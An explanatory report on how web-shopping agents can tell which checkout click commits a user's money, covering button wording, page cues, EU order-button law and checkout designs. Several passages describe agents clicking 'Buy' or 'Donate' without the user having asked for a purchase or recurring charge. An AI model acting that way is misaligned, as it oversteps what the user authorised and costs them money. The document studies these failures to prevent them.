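A label is much more informative if it includes an amount, since a shop has little reason to print "€48.00" on a button that doesn't charge it. A plain "Pay" is also strong evidence on sites with consistent wording. The GOV.UK Design System's *Button*, guidance for British government websites, recommends "Pay" for making a payment, "Save and continue" for steps that save the user's information, and "Continue" for steps that don't. Commercial shops choose their own wording, though some countries' laws limit it.

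PayPal gives its button labels fixed meanings. A buyer who pays with PayPal usually passes through a review page on PayPal's site, and the shop chooses which button appears there. According to PayPal's *Pay Now or continue*, "Pay Now" completes the transaction on that page, while "Continue" returns the buyer to the shop to complete it. The wording can vary, however. *PayPal for API only*, a developer guide from the payment processor Checkout.com, describes a "Complete purchase" button for the "Pay Now" setting. Clicking it completes the payment without further action by the customer.

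Stripe's checkout pages also let a shop choose the final button's label from four types: auto, book, donate and pay. "Book" suggests a reservation, but clicking it can take the payment. Since November 2024, shops have also been able to use "donate" for recurring payments (Stripe, *Customize the submit button recurring Payment Links and Checkout Sessions*, 2024). An agent told to give a charity 20 euros once could therefore click "Donate" and commit the user to 20 euros every month.

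Searching labels for purchase words works badly even in a simple shop. Suppose a guardrail flags every label that contains "pay", "order" or "checkout". In the lamp shop, it would correctly flag "Place order", which makes the purchase, but it would also flag "Go to checkout", "Pay by card" and "Review order", which don't. If the shop renamed "Place order" to "Continue", the guardrail would miss the purchase and still raise the three false alarms.

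### The same word on two pages

Suppose the lamp shop puts a "Continue" button after the address form, where click 3 saves the address, and another under the final total, where click 7 spends 48 euros. The accessibility tree would show the same role and name for both buttons, and they could have the same colour and position.

People have trouble with "Continue" too. *Contextual words are usability poison*, an article published by March 2010 by the e-commerce research company Baymard Institute, reports that 3 out of 10 test subjects ran into problems with the word. The article imagines a bookstore where a shopper ready to pay would read it as "continue to checkout" and one who wants two more books would read it as "continue shopping". Even a button labelled "Continue Shopping" misled some test subjects, and a Baymard employee speculated that they had clicked after reading only the first word.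 A model receives the whole label, but a label that says only "Continue" is still ambiguous.

*2024 E-Commerce Checkout* (Scott, 2024) describes a case from Baymard's later research, which included more than 200 test sessions. A woman ordering on Uber Eats reached a "Next" button with her card number and the subtotal on the screen, and couldn't tell whether clicking it would charge her or take her to another page. It led to the driver's tip, a step that came before she submitted the order. An agent that asked for confirmation at "Next" would have raised an understandable false alarm.

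A "checkout" button can be the first or last button in the purchase process. In the lamp shop, "Go to checkout" only opens a page. But *Is your e-commerce payment button clear*, an article by the British law firm Myerson, lists "checkout" with "pay now" and "confirm order" among the buttons customers use to confirm that they want to place an order.

Shops may also have a commercial reason to choose the vaguer word. Blue Stout's *Here's how to use tone to increase conversions at checkout* recommends wording that makes buying feel like "a next step". The marketing agency credits new button wording, with "Continue" in place of "Checkout", for raising a health-supplement brand's conversion rate by 4.5 percent on desktop and 2.6 percent on mobile. The agency's own figures for one client are weak evidence that the wording sells more, but the example shows that at least one shop chose the less informative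 label on purpose.

### What the rest of the page adds

When the label names only progress, the agent has to look at what surrounds it. Five cues are particularly useful:

- **A stated total.** A final total with delivery and tax suggests that the shop has everything it needs to charge the buyer. A subtotal is weaker, as the Uber Eats case shows.
- **A card on file.** If the page shows a saved card, a click can charge it without another form. If the buyer hasn't yet chosen a payment method, "Continue" probably leads to that choice.
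- **A terms sentence next to the button.** "By clicking Continue, you agree to pay €48.00" ties the obligation to that button. "By continuing, you accept our privacy policy" can appear under an address form and has nothing to do with payment.
- **A step indicator.** If the page marks "Payment" as the current step and shows "Review" after it, the shop expects at least one more click.
- **A later review page.** A line such as "You can check your order before you pay" makes a commitment unlikely. If the page already shows the lamp, the address and the total, the buyer is probably on the review page now, which is where Baymard Institute places the "Place Order" button.

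PayPal's review page shows how the first and last cues work together. In *Update order details*, PayPal tells shops to use "Continue" when the amount or other details might change before the buyer completes the order. Delivery may still have to be added, for example. According to pub.dev's *FPayPalUserAction enum*, documentation for a third-party add-on for app developers, PayPal hides the total when the button says "Continue" and displays it when the button says "Pay Now".

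But an agent can't tell from the label "Continue" whether a particular shop will show the promised last page. PayPal asks shops to show no more than one additional page after that button. If a shop collected the money as soon as the buyer returned, clicking "Continue" would be the commitment step. A shop can also end up with the wrong label by accident, because PayPal's order request defaults to "Continue" and its script for web pages defaults to "Pay Now". PayPal reminds developers who use both to choose the same setting.

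Some pages use "Continue" to mislead. *Don't Click That* (2026), a paper on teaching web agents to resist deceptive interfaces, gives example criteria for judging a click. The criteria distinguish a "Continue" that unlocks an article from one that starts a subscription, and they list pre-ticked subscription boxes and pop-ups that demand action as warning signs. They also advise against blindly clicking the most prominent button, because a deceptive page may make the trap large and colourful and put the safe option in small grey text.

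The cues that identify a purchase can also encourage an agent to make one. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the user's task with "xxxx" and tested agents in several simulated environments, including the online store WebShop. In WebShop, a page suggested buying when a selection had already been made for every option, such as size or colour, although the agent could not know what the user wanted. Agents generally acted more often in such states than in states that left a choice open. So an agent may click "Buy" because the page looks ready for it, without checking whether the user asked for a purchase.

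To use the cues, a model must also predict what a click will do, and current models are far from perfect at that. *EvoGUI* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) turned recorded web sessions into 3,000 questions that asked models to put screens in order, infer which action had changed one screen into another, or pick the screen that would follow an action. The best of 28 model configurations scored 60.4 on the benchmark's measure, and larger models and models specialized for operating interfaces were not reliably better. The questions covered websites in general, so the score does not measure how often models misjudge purchases.

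### Two cues and a "Continue" button: an invented calculation

In an invented example, 500 of 10,000 "Continue" buttons from many checkouts, or 5 percent, place an order. This 5 percent is the prior probability, the agent's estimate of how likely a "Continue" button is to place an order before it looks at the rest of the page.

First the agent sees a final total. Suppose a total appears on the page with 80 percent of the buttons that commit money and 20 percent of the harmless ones. Then the agent sees a sentence saying that clicking means agreeing to pay. Suppose that, among buttons with a total, this sentence accompanies 60 percent of the committing ones and 2 percent of the harmless ones.

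| Buttons labelled "Continue" | Committing | Harmless | Probability of a commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 500 | 9,500 | 500 / 10,000 = 5% |
| With a final total | 400 | 1,900 | 400 / 2,300 = 17% |
| With a final total and the sentence | 240 | 38 | 240 / 278 = 86% |

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds. The starting odds are 5 to 95. The total is four times as common with committing buttons (80 / 20), and the sentence is 30 times as common (60 / 2):

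5/95 × 4 × 30 ≈ 6.3, and 6.3 / (1 + 6.3) ≈ 86%

Now suppose the second cue is a step indicator with "Review" still to come. If, among buttons shown with a total, it accompanies 2 percent of the committing ones and 50 percent of the harmless ones, 8 committing and 950 harmless buttons remain. The probability that the button commits money falls to 8 / 958, or 0.8 percent, lower than before the agent saw the total.

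An agent also needs a threshold for asking the user to confirm. If it asks at every "Continue" with a final total, it catches 400 of the 500 purchases, a recall of 80 percent, but raises 1,900 false alarms. If it asks only when the sentence also appears, it raises just 38 false alarms, but its recall falls to 48 percent and it places 260 orders without asking. An unwanted order usually harms the user more than a few seconds' interruption, so the agent should ask well before it is 86 percent sure.

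Real cues are harder to combine. Measuring each cue separately and multiplying the results assumes that the cues are independent within each group. If a popular shop template always prints the total and the terms sentence together, the terms sentence adds almost no information beyond the total, and multiplying would make the agent too confident.

### Labels in other languages

In some languages, one verb covers actions that have separate verbs in English. Norwegian "bestille" can mean ordering goods or booking a table, so clicking "Bestill" may cost 48 euros on a lamp shop's site and nothing on a restaurant's. Finnish "tilaa" can mean "order" or "subscribe". An agent that reads it as "order" could recognize that the click costs money but miss that the charge will recur.

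A literal translation can suggest a payment where there is none, or miss one that is there. Dutch "afrekenen" means to settle the bill, but a shop can put it on the cart button that only opens the checkout. French "Valider", literally "validate", can appear on a button that saves an address or one that places an order. In 2022, Stripe's Japanese button for subscriptions read 申し込む, which a dictionary may translate as "apply". An agent relying on that translation could mistake a recurring payment for an application form.

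Digits can also change with the language. In the Bengali version of a test shop, for instance, a total of 48 may appear as ৪৮. A guardrail that matches only the digits 0 to 9 next to a currency sign would miss it.

*X-WebAgentBench* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests how well agents shop in languages other than English. It translates the WebShop store, including its buttons, into 14 languages. It also machine-translates WebShop's shopping instructions and keeps 200 per language after quality checks. The score measures how well the product that the agent buys fits the instruction. GPT-4o averaged 37.1 out of 100 when it worked in the local language, more than 20 points below the English result that the paper cites from earlier work. A prompting method designed to help the model across languages raised the average only to 37.9.

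Translating the store into English first lowered GPT-4o's average score to 29.0 and its Arabic score from 41.3 to 2.2, although it helped some smaller models. The researchers also gave agents an optional translation tool, but the agents never used it in any of the 14 languages. They apparently did not recognize when they needed help, which would also be a problem at an unfamiliar "Tilaa" button.

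The second benchmark, *LOWAGENT* (Monjur, Nisar and colleagues, 2026), is more recent and includes current models. It has six websites in English, Bengali, Hindi, Urdu and Amharic, with the same code and database for every version. The table gives the percentage of 75 text-based tasks that each model completed on the shopping site.

| Model | English | Bengali | Hindi | Urdu | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
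| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 93.3 | 90.7 | 88.0 | 92.0 | 86.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.3 | 72.0 | 73.3 | 61.3 | 57.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 90.7 | 64.0 | 61.3 | 44.0 | 48.0 |

The three models are almost equal in English but differ by up to 48 points in Urdu, so an English test would not have shown which one is most reliable on an Urdu shopping site. All three ran at their lowest reasoning setting, and more reasoning might narrow the gap. *GTA* (2026), which generated tasks for web agents on real sites, also found that two agents succeeded less often on non-English sites than on English ones.

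None of these results isolates the purchase button, because an agent can also fail earlier in the task. In one Bengali example from LOWAGENT, the agent skipped the price filter and picked an item that was too expensive. The benchmark also combines filling in a form and submitting it into one action, so an agent can't complete the checkout form and then pause before the button. A direct test would show agents the same final page in several languages and ask them whether each button commits money.

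Microsoft supports Fara-7B only in English and warns that it may perform worse in other languages. The model's standard instructions tell it to stop at "Critical Points", with English examples such as "Checkout", "Book", "Purchase" and "Order". On a Finnish site, the model first has to recognize that "Tilaa" means "Order". The model must also stop when a transaction requires personal information, which gives some protection because a new customer has to enter an address before reaching the last button. But if the shop has already saved a returning customer's address and card, the model may reach "Tilaa" without stopping.

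## Do laws on order-button wording give agents a reliable signal?

Article 8(2) of the European Union's Consumer Rights Directive (*Directive 2011/83/EU*, 2011) requires the button that places an order to carry only the words "order with obligation to pay" or an equally unambiguous phrase. If a shop breaks this rule, the contract or order does not bind the consumer.

According to the directive's preamble, consumers should be able to tell the moment they take on the obligation to pay, and the same reasoning would apply to an agent. For the lamp, that moment is click 7. Article 8(2) also requires the shop to show the product's main features, the total price and the length of any contract directly before the order. On a shop that complies, an agent should therefore find both a clear label and a final total.

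### The required words in different languages

Germany introduced its rule before the EU-wide one took effect. At the time, vzbv (2012), the federation of German consumer organizations, noted that the last button in reputable shops usually read "bestellen" (order) or "Bestellung abschicken" (send order). The new law would require "kaufen" (buy) or similar wording.

The rule is now in section 312j of the German Civil Code. Its third paragraph allows nothing on the button except "zahlungspflichtig bestellen", which means "order with obligation to pay", or a corresponding unambiguous phrase. Under the fourth paragraph, a contract comes into being only if the trader has complied. The Austrian statute, which the legal database JUSLINE reproduces, uses the same German words. Other language versions of the directive have their own phrase:

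| Language | Words for the button |
|---|---|
| French | commande avec obligation de paiement |
| Spanish | pedido con obligación de pago |
| Italian | ordine con obbligo di pagare |
| Dutch | bestelling met betalingsverplichting |
| Polish | zamówienie z obowiązkiem zapłaty |

A guardrail could store these phrases and match them without translation, which would avoid the trouble with words like "tilaa" and "afrekenen". But it would miss many lawful buttons, because the official phrase is only an example and shops may use others.

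Lawyers and authorities disagree about which other phrases are clear enough. The European Commission's guidance on the directive is not legally binding. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *ECJ Ruling*, the guidance classes "buy now", "pay now" and "confirm purchase" as probably acceptable. *Complete booking*, an article by the law firm FSP, lists "register" and "confirm" among the labels the guidance classes as inadequate. Europakonsument, the website of the European Consumer Centre in Austria, accepts "buy" but rejects "order", "start" and "continue".

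A local court in Cologne was even stricter and rejected "purchase now" because a customer can agree to a purchase without owing the price immediately, for example in a sale on trial. Mondaq's *When purchase now is not enough* criticizes the decision and notes that most legal writers disagree with it.

The lamp shop's "Place order" button would fail the Austrian centre's standard because it mentions an order but not payment, so the French buyer might not owe the 48 euros. But the shop's server would still create the order and attempt the payment, and the card issuer would have no reason to check the label. Click 7 therefore remains the commitment step.

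### A hotel booking and a rent claim

In July 2018, a man in Germany used Booking.com to reserve four double rooms at a hotel for the following May. He clicked "Ich reserviere" (I'll reserve), entered his details and his companions' names, and then clicked "Buchung abschließen" (complete booking). He never turned up, so the hotel billed him 2,240 euros in cancellation fees and, when he didn't pay, sued him in the local court in Bottrop.

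The Bottrop court had to decide whether "Buchung abschließen" was clear enough. Another German court had looked at the whole booking process in such cases, but the Bottrop judges doubted this approach and asked the Court of Justice of the European Union. That court ruled in *Fuhrmann-2* (2022) that only the words on the button count.

The judges reasoned that a consumer should not have to infer from the circumstances that a click creates a binding promise to pay. They found the burden on shops small, since changing the words on a button costs little. They left the Bottrop court to judge the hotel's label by whether German speakers "necessarily and systematically" associate "booking" with an obligation to pay. If they don't, the label is ambiguous. The Bottrop judges had already observed that people often use the word for a free reservation.

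An agent should infer the obligation to pay from the circumstances, which the judges would not ask of a consumer. Room prices had appeared earlier in the booking, and the customer had already chosen dates and named his guests, so an agent would have had good reason to treat "Buchung abschließen" as a commitment. If it had looked only at the label, as a court must, it might have concluded that the click would not commit any money.

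The second ruling concerned a payment that might never fall due. A tenant in Germany whose rent exceeded the legal maximum used a website to hire Conny, a company that recovers overpaid rent. He ticked a box accepting the terms and clicked the order button. Under those terms, he would owe a third of a year's rent savings if Conny succeeded, and nothing otherwise. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Online orders* (2024), the landlords argued that Conny had no valid authority to act for the tenant because the button's label did not mention an obligation to pay.

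The court held that the labelling duty applies even if the payment depends on a later condition. Otherwise, a trader could avoid the duty by adding a condition to its terms and mention the payment only once it fell due. The court also left the tenant free to confirm the order. *Transparency about online payments* (2024), a post on a blog about European consumer law, describes this as an important clarification because the consumer can choose whether to avoid the contract, so a trader can't easily use the rule against the person it protects. Conny later changed its button, according to ECC Netherlands' *Court of Justice*.

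An order with Conny is harder for an agent to recognize than a lamp purchase, because a page like this can lack a total or a card field when the fee depends on a result nobody knows yet. But if Conny succeeds, the tenant owes the fee without doing anything more, so the click meets the definition of a commitment step. The best evidence would be in the terms, which the tenant accepted by ticking a box.

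### "Send" and "Buy now and proceed to payment"

Two recent German cases show that button labels still cause disputes years after the rule took effect. In the first, an estate agent guided a prospective buyer through an online process that ended with a button labelled "Send". The customer later bought the property and refused to pay the commission. On October 9, 2025, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that "Send" did not meet the requirements and that explanations elsewhere on the page could not make up for it (Lindloff, 2026, *Online brokerage agreements*). According to the law firm Heuking (2026), the court overturned an appeal court decision that had favoured the broker and sent the case back.

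Lindloff, a German lawyer, describes the consequence as stricter than a right to avoid the contract. The brokerage agreement never came into being, and the customer did not create it by attending viewings or using the broker's other services. A later confirmation would also have to make the cost clear.

Clicking "Send" was not quite a commitment step under the definition used here, because the customer would owe the commission only if they later decided to buy the property. But the click would have added a substantial cost to buying it. An agent that filled in the form to arrange a viewing without telling the user about the commission would have done the user a disservice.

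The second case is about a 29.95-euro online seminar on trading strategies. A consumer association sued Digistore24, the company that operated the order page, and won in Landgericht Hildesheim's *Urteil 11 O 5/25* (2026), a judgment of a regional court. The customer went through three buttons:

| Label | What the click did |
|---|---|
| Jetzt Buchen (Book now) | Opened Digistore24's order page |
| Bestellung abschließen (Complete order) | Opened a window over the page with the price and another button |
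| Jetzt kaufen und weiter zur Zahlung (Buy now and proceed to payment) | Submitted a binding offer, according to the company's terms |

An agent that relied on the labels alone would probably stop at "Complete order", which would be a false alarm because that button only opened a window. It could then miss the actual commitment by mistaking the third button for a link to a payment page, especially if the user had told it to go as far as the payment and stop. The company's terms treated the customer as bound by that click, before any payment.

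The judges found the third label ambiguous because customers could not tell whether the click bound them or only the payment that followed. In their view, "Kaufen" did not make this clear, since people may also use the word for putting goods in a cart. The judges banned the company from using this order process and threatened fines of up to 250,000 euros for each violation.

Digistore24 appealed, and in May 2026 the higher regional court in Celle found that the appeal had no prospect of success. Lindloff (2026), in *Design of Online Ordering and Booking Processes*, reports that the Celle judges objected mainly to the words "and proceed to payment". They also held that a series of similar-sounding buttons can weaken the warning on the last one.

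Larger companies have also faced legal challenges over their order buttons. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a regional consumer association, took legal action over the buttons for ad-free subscriptions to Facebook and Instagram. In another case, before the Landgericht Karlsruhe (2026), the claimant argued that consumers could not tell from the final button that clicking it would commit them to pay.

### Purchases outside the rule

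The directive covers only purchases that consumers make from commercial sellers. A wholesaler that sells only to businesses can label its button "Submit", and so can a private person selling a used lamp. The version consolidated in May 2022 also excludes financial services, gambling, healthcare and the rental of homes. An agent that places a bet therefore can't expect the phrase, although the stake may leave the account at once. Most of the directive's rules don't apply to passenger transport or package holidays, but the button rule does, so an airline selling a ticket to a consumer has to comply.

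Orders by email or similar individual messages are another exception, which the Austrian statute states explicitly. If a user's agent writes to a small shop and asks it to send a lamp, the agent makes the commitment without ever seeing an order button. But the exception is narrow. According to Lindloff, Germany's Federal Court of Justice requires consumers to word the message themselves, so a shop can't avoid the button rule by calling its order form a message.

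The UK's Consumer Contracts Regulations of 2013 still contain the rule, including the words "order with obligation to pay". British judges no longer have to follow new decisions of the EU's Court of Justice, but Deka Chambers, a set of English barristers, expected Fuhrmann-2 to influence them heavily if a similar claim arose (*A Recent Development in Consumer Protection*, 2022). An agent can therefore look for the same evidence on a British shopping site as on an Irish one.

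Japan regulates the final confirmation screen instead of prescribing a phrase for the order button. Since June 2022, its Act on Specified Commercial Transactions has required online sellers to show the quantity, the price, when and how to pay, the delivery time and the cancellation terms on that screen. The act also bars sellers from disguising that the customer is submitting an order, and it lets customers cancel if they ordered because of a misleading screen. On a Japanese site, an agent's best evidence that it is about to place an order is therefore a page with all these details together, regardless of the button's wording.

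The United States has no general rule on the wording of order buttons. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 covers subscriptions that renew unless the customer cancels, not ordinary one-time purchases. The seller must disclose the terms clearly and get the customer's express informed consent before charging, but the act doesn't prescribe any words.

### What an agent can conclude from the phrase

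A button with the official phrase almost certainly commits the customer to pay. Shops have little reason to put that phrase on a button that only opens another page, because the wording would scare customers away. The accepted alternatives are weaker evidence, because a shop can also put "Buy now" on a product page, where the click only opens the checkout.

An agent learns much less from the phrase's absence than from its presence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents make 1,000 purchases in EU shops and 1,000 in American ones, and that each purchase takes eight clicks, one of which commits money. Each group then has 1,000 committing clicks and 7,000 harmless ones. In the EU shops, the official phrase or an accepted alternative appears on 700 of the committing buttons and seven of the harmless ones. In the American shops, it appears on ten committing buttons and no harmless ones.

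| Buttons | Committing | Harmless | Share that commit money |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, in either group | 1,000 | 7,000 | 12.5% |
| EU, with the phrase | 700 | 7 | 99% |
| EU, without it | 300 | 6,993 | 4.1% |
| US, with the phrase | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| US, without it | 990 | 7,000 | 12.4% |

An agent that asked for confirmation only when it saw such a phrase would raise seven false alarms in the EU shops but place 300 orders there without asking. In the American shops, it would place 990 orders without asking. Almost no button there has the phrase, so its absence barely changes the probability that a click commits money.

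A guardrail can therefore stop whenever it finds the phrase, without consulting a model, and judge every other button by the total, the saved card and the other cues. Even on an EU site, a missing phrase is only weak evidence that a button is safe to click. The shops that ignore the rule may be the ones where an accidental order is hardest to undo, and a fraudulent shop has no reason to comply.

The figures in the table are invented because there is little public data on how many shops comply. Court cases establish that some don't, but they can't give a rate because consumer associations choose whom to sue. In January 2023, the European Commission and national authorities published a check of 399 online shops. They found at least one of three manipulative practices on 148 of them, or 37 percent: fake countdown timers, hidden information, and designs that steer customers towards a purchase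 or subscription. These figures suggest that many shops use manipulative practices, but they don't measure how many use an unlawful order button.

A useful survey would record the labels on the last button and the earlier buttons of several hundred checkouts in each country. Its results could replace the 700, the seven and the 300 with real numbers. In doubtful cases, the researchers would have to go through with the order, or at least get the shop's cooperation, to be sure which click committed the money.

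An agent would be wrong to treat an unlabelled button as safe just because the consumer isn't bound. The law decides who should end up with the money, but this can take a long time. The hotel guest clicked in July 2018 and was billed in May 2019. The Court of Justice ruled in April 2022, and the Bottrop court still had to decide the case after that. The guest had not paid, but a buyer whose card the shop has already charged has to get the money back.

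### When software clicks the button

The button rule is written for a person who reads the label. Article 8(2) requires the trader to ensure that the consumer "explicitly acknowledges" the obligation to pay when placing the order. In both Luxembourg cases, a person clicked. If an agent clicks "Order with obligation to pay" on a user's behalf, the user may never have seen those words.

The user could argue that no acknowledgement took place, because the directive defines a consumer as a natural person and, unlike its definition of a trader, doesn't include others acting on that person's behalf. The shop could answer that it labelled the button correctly, that its server can't easily distinguish an agent's click from a person's, and that the user chose to delegate the purchase. The shop's argument seems stronger for the labelling duty, because the directive makes the trader responsible for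 the words on the button and the trader can't control who reads them.

Whether an agent's click counts as its user's own depends on national law, as does when a contract forms. There are two international models for such laws, but neither is binding unless a legislature adopts it.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. Under it, an action taken by an automated system counts as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. But the other party can't rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew this or should have known.

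If the user asks the agent only for the total with delivery and the agent orders the lamp, the user could perhaps show that the order was unexpected. But the order would have a correct name, address and card number, so the shop would have no reason to suspect a mistake. Under the model law, the shop could probably rely on the order, and the user would be left with the ordinary consumer rights. The result might be different if an agent ordered 48 lamps for one flat, since the shop might then be expected to notice.

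The European Law Institute, an independent organization of lawyers and scholars, has drawn up model rules for digital assistants that conclude consumer contracts. These rules also start from the principle that the assistant's actions count as the consumer's. Most US states have reached a similar result by adopting the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which a contract can form through the interaction of electronic agents even if no individual was aware of the agents' actions.

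If the agent's click counts as the user's, the button's label determines who bears the risk of a misjudged click. A shop that labels the button "Order with obligation to pay" has met its duty and can hold the user to the order, but an EU consumer isn't bound by a click on "Continue", whether a person or an agent made it. A correct label therefore protects the user only if the agent reads it and acts on it. Article 8(2) requires the words to be "easily legible", and the courts judge them by what an average consumer would understand, so a label drawn as an image may be lawful even though some agents can't read it.

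An agent comes closest to what the directive describes when it pauses at the button and shows the user its wording, because the user then knows about the obligation to pay just before the order is placed. If the user has instead told the agent to "buy a lamp for up to 50 euros", the acknowledgement comes earlier and does not relate to a particular shop, product or total. It is an open question whether that is enough under Article 8(2), and a shop that wanted certainty would have to ask its customers to confirm the order themselves.

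EU lawmakers could settle the matter in the Digital Fairness Act, a planned law on manipulative design and other online consumer problems. The European Commission consulted the public on it in 2025, and its 2026 work programme scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would then have to agree on it, so Article 8(2), which lawmakers wrote for people reading buttons, will apply to agents' purchases for some time.

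## How do multi-step and localized checkouts move or blur the final step?

The click that commits money comes seventh at the lamp shop because the shop spreads its checkout over several pages and ends with a review. Another shop could complete the same sale on the third click, or take the order in the browser and leave the buyer to pay in a banking app or at a supermarket till.

### Three checkout designs

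In the first design, separate pages lead to a review page. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, offers this as an option. Its *Set up order processing and archiving* describes a "Review order" page that opens after the customer enters contact, shipping and payment details. The customer can still change these details there, and commits the money by clicking "Pay now".

An agent can easily misjudge the button under a completed card form, because the same form can appear in two shops with a button that spends 48 euros in one and nothing in the other. Adyen's *Two-step checkout* explains how a shop adds a review page to Adyen's ready-made form, which normally has a "Pay" button that sends the payment request. The shop hides this button and adds its own, which only stores the payment data on the shop's server and opens the review page. A "Pay" button on that page then sends the request.

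An agent may not be able to tell from the page's code which click commits money. In the sample code from Stripe's *Build two-step confirmation*, both clicks submit a form. The first creates a token for the payment details, and the second confirms the payment. The card fields are on the first page, while the review page may show only the card's brand and last four digits. A guardrail that looks for card fields would therefore raise a false alarm at the first click and miss the purchase at the second.

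A review page is a good place for the agent to ask the user to confirm the purchase, but the wait can't be too long. Adyen's stored payment data expires after an hour. If the user answers later than that, the payment fails and the agent has to start the checkout again.

The second design is a one-page checkout whose sections unfold in turn, often called an accordion. *Always Collapse Completed Accordion Checkout Steps into Summaries* (Scott, 2023) reports on Baymard Institute's usability tests of such checkouts. They often have no separate review step, so the button in the last section commits the money. On some sites, completed sections shrank to a heading such as "Shipping Address" or "Payment Details". An agent's last screenshot might then show a few headings and a button, with no address to check.

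Most test participants experienced these checkouts as several steps, but an agent that counts page loads would notice only one if the web address stays the same throughout. Going back to check an earlier section is also risky, because the browser's "Back" button sometimes took participants to the cart, and an agent sent there would have to redo the checkout.

Other shops combine the review with the payment. Adobe's *Checkout process and options*, a guide to the company's shop software, describes a checkout where the customer clicks "Next" after choosing the delivery method to reach a step called "Review and Payments". There the customer selects a payment method, checks the details, accepts the terms if the shop requires it, and places the order. On a site built this way, "Review" in the step indicator can mean that the next order button commits the money, whereas in the lamp shop it meant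 that another page was still to come.

In the third design, the shop drops the review page for some buyers. In *How to add a confirmation step to my checkout flow?*, an undated thread in Shopify's forum, an employee told a user who wanted the review page that the setting depended on the store's country. Shopify typically enabled the page only where the law required it, because it had found that the extra step drastically reduced sales. A buyer could therefore see a review page in one Shopify store and pay directly in another that looks the same.

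Checkout can also be shorter for returning customers. If the lamp shop has saved a customer's address and card, it might open the final page straight away, so that the purchase takes three clicks: "Add to cart", "Go to checkout" and "Place order". An agent that had learned the route with a new account would expect four more harmless clicks after "Go to checkout".

| Design | Commitment step | Likely mistake |
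|---|---|---|
| Separate pages with a review | The button on the review page | A false alarm at the button under the card fields |
| One page with unfolding sections | The button in the last section | A missed purchase, because the page seems not to have changed |
| No review page for some buyers | The button under the card fields or next to the saved card | A missed purchase, because the agent expects a review |

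Some checkouts ask for card details after the customer clicks the order button. *Checkout Payments*, documentation from the shop software maker Oro, describes a multi-step checkout in which the payment dialog opens when the customer submits the order. An agent that expects a purchase only after card details are requested would treat the order button as harmless. If the dialog then charges a saved card or leaves the order in place unpaid, the agent has already placed an order without recognizing it.

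### A second "Pay now" after the purchase

A click after the commitment step can also cost money. Some Shopify stores use apps that offer the customer another product once the payment is complete. According to Shopify's *Build a post purchase offer*, the offer appears between the payment step and the order status page. If the customer accepts, Shopify adds the product to the existing order.

Memberr's *What customers see*, the documentation for the company's app, describes a page that offers a second product after the first payment. The page has a button that begins with "Pay now" and a notice that the shop will charge the saved card immediately. An agent expecting a receipt could conclude that the first payment had failed, click "Pay now" again and buy the second product. Approval for the first purchase doesn't cover this charge, so the agent should treat the second button as a separate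 commitment step. The page's other button, "Decline offer", is a useful clue, since a page reporting a failed payment is unlikely to have one.

These pages don't always appear. Shopify, for instance, doesn't show the offers when the order includes a subscription or the customer uses certain payment methods. A developer who tests an agent with one payment method could therefore miss an offer that a user with another method gets.

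### When the buyer pays outside the shop

With a card purchase, the same click usually binds the buyer and starts the payment. Many local payment methods separate the two, and whichever comes first is the commitment step. The table applies where the shop's order button concludes the contract, as it does in France.

| Payment method | Click that binds the buyer | What moves the money |
|---|---|---|
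| Bank redirect, such as iDEAL | The shop's order button | The buyer's approval on the bank's site or in its app |
| QR payment, such as Pix | The shop's order button, after which a code appears | The buyer's approval in a banking app |
| Invoice or pay-later plan | The order button | A later transfer, or automatic charges with no further click |
| Voucher | The order button, after which the shop issues the voucher | Payment at a shop's till |
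| Cash on delivery | The order button | Cash handed to the courier |

With iDEAL, the Dutch bank payment method, the shop sends the buyer to another site to authorize the payment, and the buyer then returns to the shop. If an agent clicks "Place order" by mistake, the user can still refuse the payment at the bank. The order may exist in the shop's system, and the user may legally owe the price, but shops usually cancel unpaid orders. The mistake is therefore less serious than with a card, as long as the user, not the agent, controls the bank login.

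Pix, the instant payment system of Brazil's central bank, works similarly. The shop displays a QR code, usually with a text version that the buyer can paste into a banking app. If the agent has access to the user's online bank, it could paste the code and approve the transfer itself. The click that moves the money would then be on a bank's page with no cart, product or order button, so an agent that looks for a checkout would miss it.

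With a pay-later plan, the checkout page for a €48 order may show "€0.00 due today" and have no card field, but clicking the order button still creates a €48 debt. The buyer has to transfer the money later if the plan uses an invoice, while instalment providers often charge a stored card on fixed dates without another click. An agent that treats the amount due today as the full cost would miss the debt in both cases.

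Vouchers, such as Brazil's boleto or payment at a Japanese convenience store, give the buyer a number or barcode for paying at a till. An unpaid order usually lapses, as with Pix. With cash on delivery, the shop sends the lamp before the buyer pays. The buyer may refuse the parcel at the door, but the shop has then paid for delivery both ways and may have a claim against the buyer.

With cash on delivery, the total on the final page can also be incomplete. In the Shopify forum thread, another merchant complained that many customers refused their orders when they learned of import fees and customs duties on delivery, and wanted a review page to prevent this. An agent buying from abroad should check whether the total includes duties before it reports the price to the user.

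### Why the bank's check comes too late

Online card payments often include a check that looks like a natural place for an agent to stop. Through 3-D Secure, a card-network protocol, the card issuer can ask the buyer to approve the payment in a banking app or enter a code. In Europe, many of these checks are done to meet a legal requirement called strong customer authentication, under which the buyer must provide at least two of three kinds of proof: something only they know, such as a password, something only they have, such as a phone, and something they are, such as a fingerprint.

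By the time an agent sees a request for an authentication code, it has already clicked "Place order". RapidDev's *How to confirm a payment intent with Stripe*, a third-party guide for developers, explains that the shop's script submits the payment details, which triggers any required authentication, and the charge then completes.

The buyer may also see no check. Adyen tells developers to prepare for two responses to a payment request, one that requires further action by the shopper and one that doesn't. According to Stripe, a successful card payment takes the buyer directly to the return page. European rules exempt some payments, including many below 30 euros and others that payment companies rate as low-risk. The 48-euro lamp is too expensive for the first exemption but could qualify for the second.

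Suppose an agent relies on the bank's check to recognize the final step. It buys ten lamps in separate orders, and the card issuer asks for a code on four of them. The agent places the other six orders without pausing. It also clicks the order button for the four that need a code, but there the user can still stop the payment. The agent's recall at the click is zero because it never pauses before clicking. The check can also cause a false alarm, because a bank may verify a customer who is only saving a card for later.

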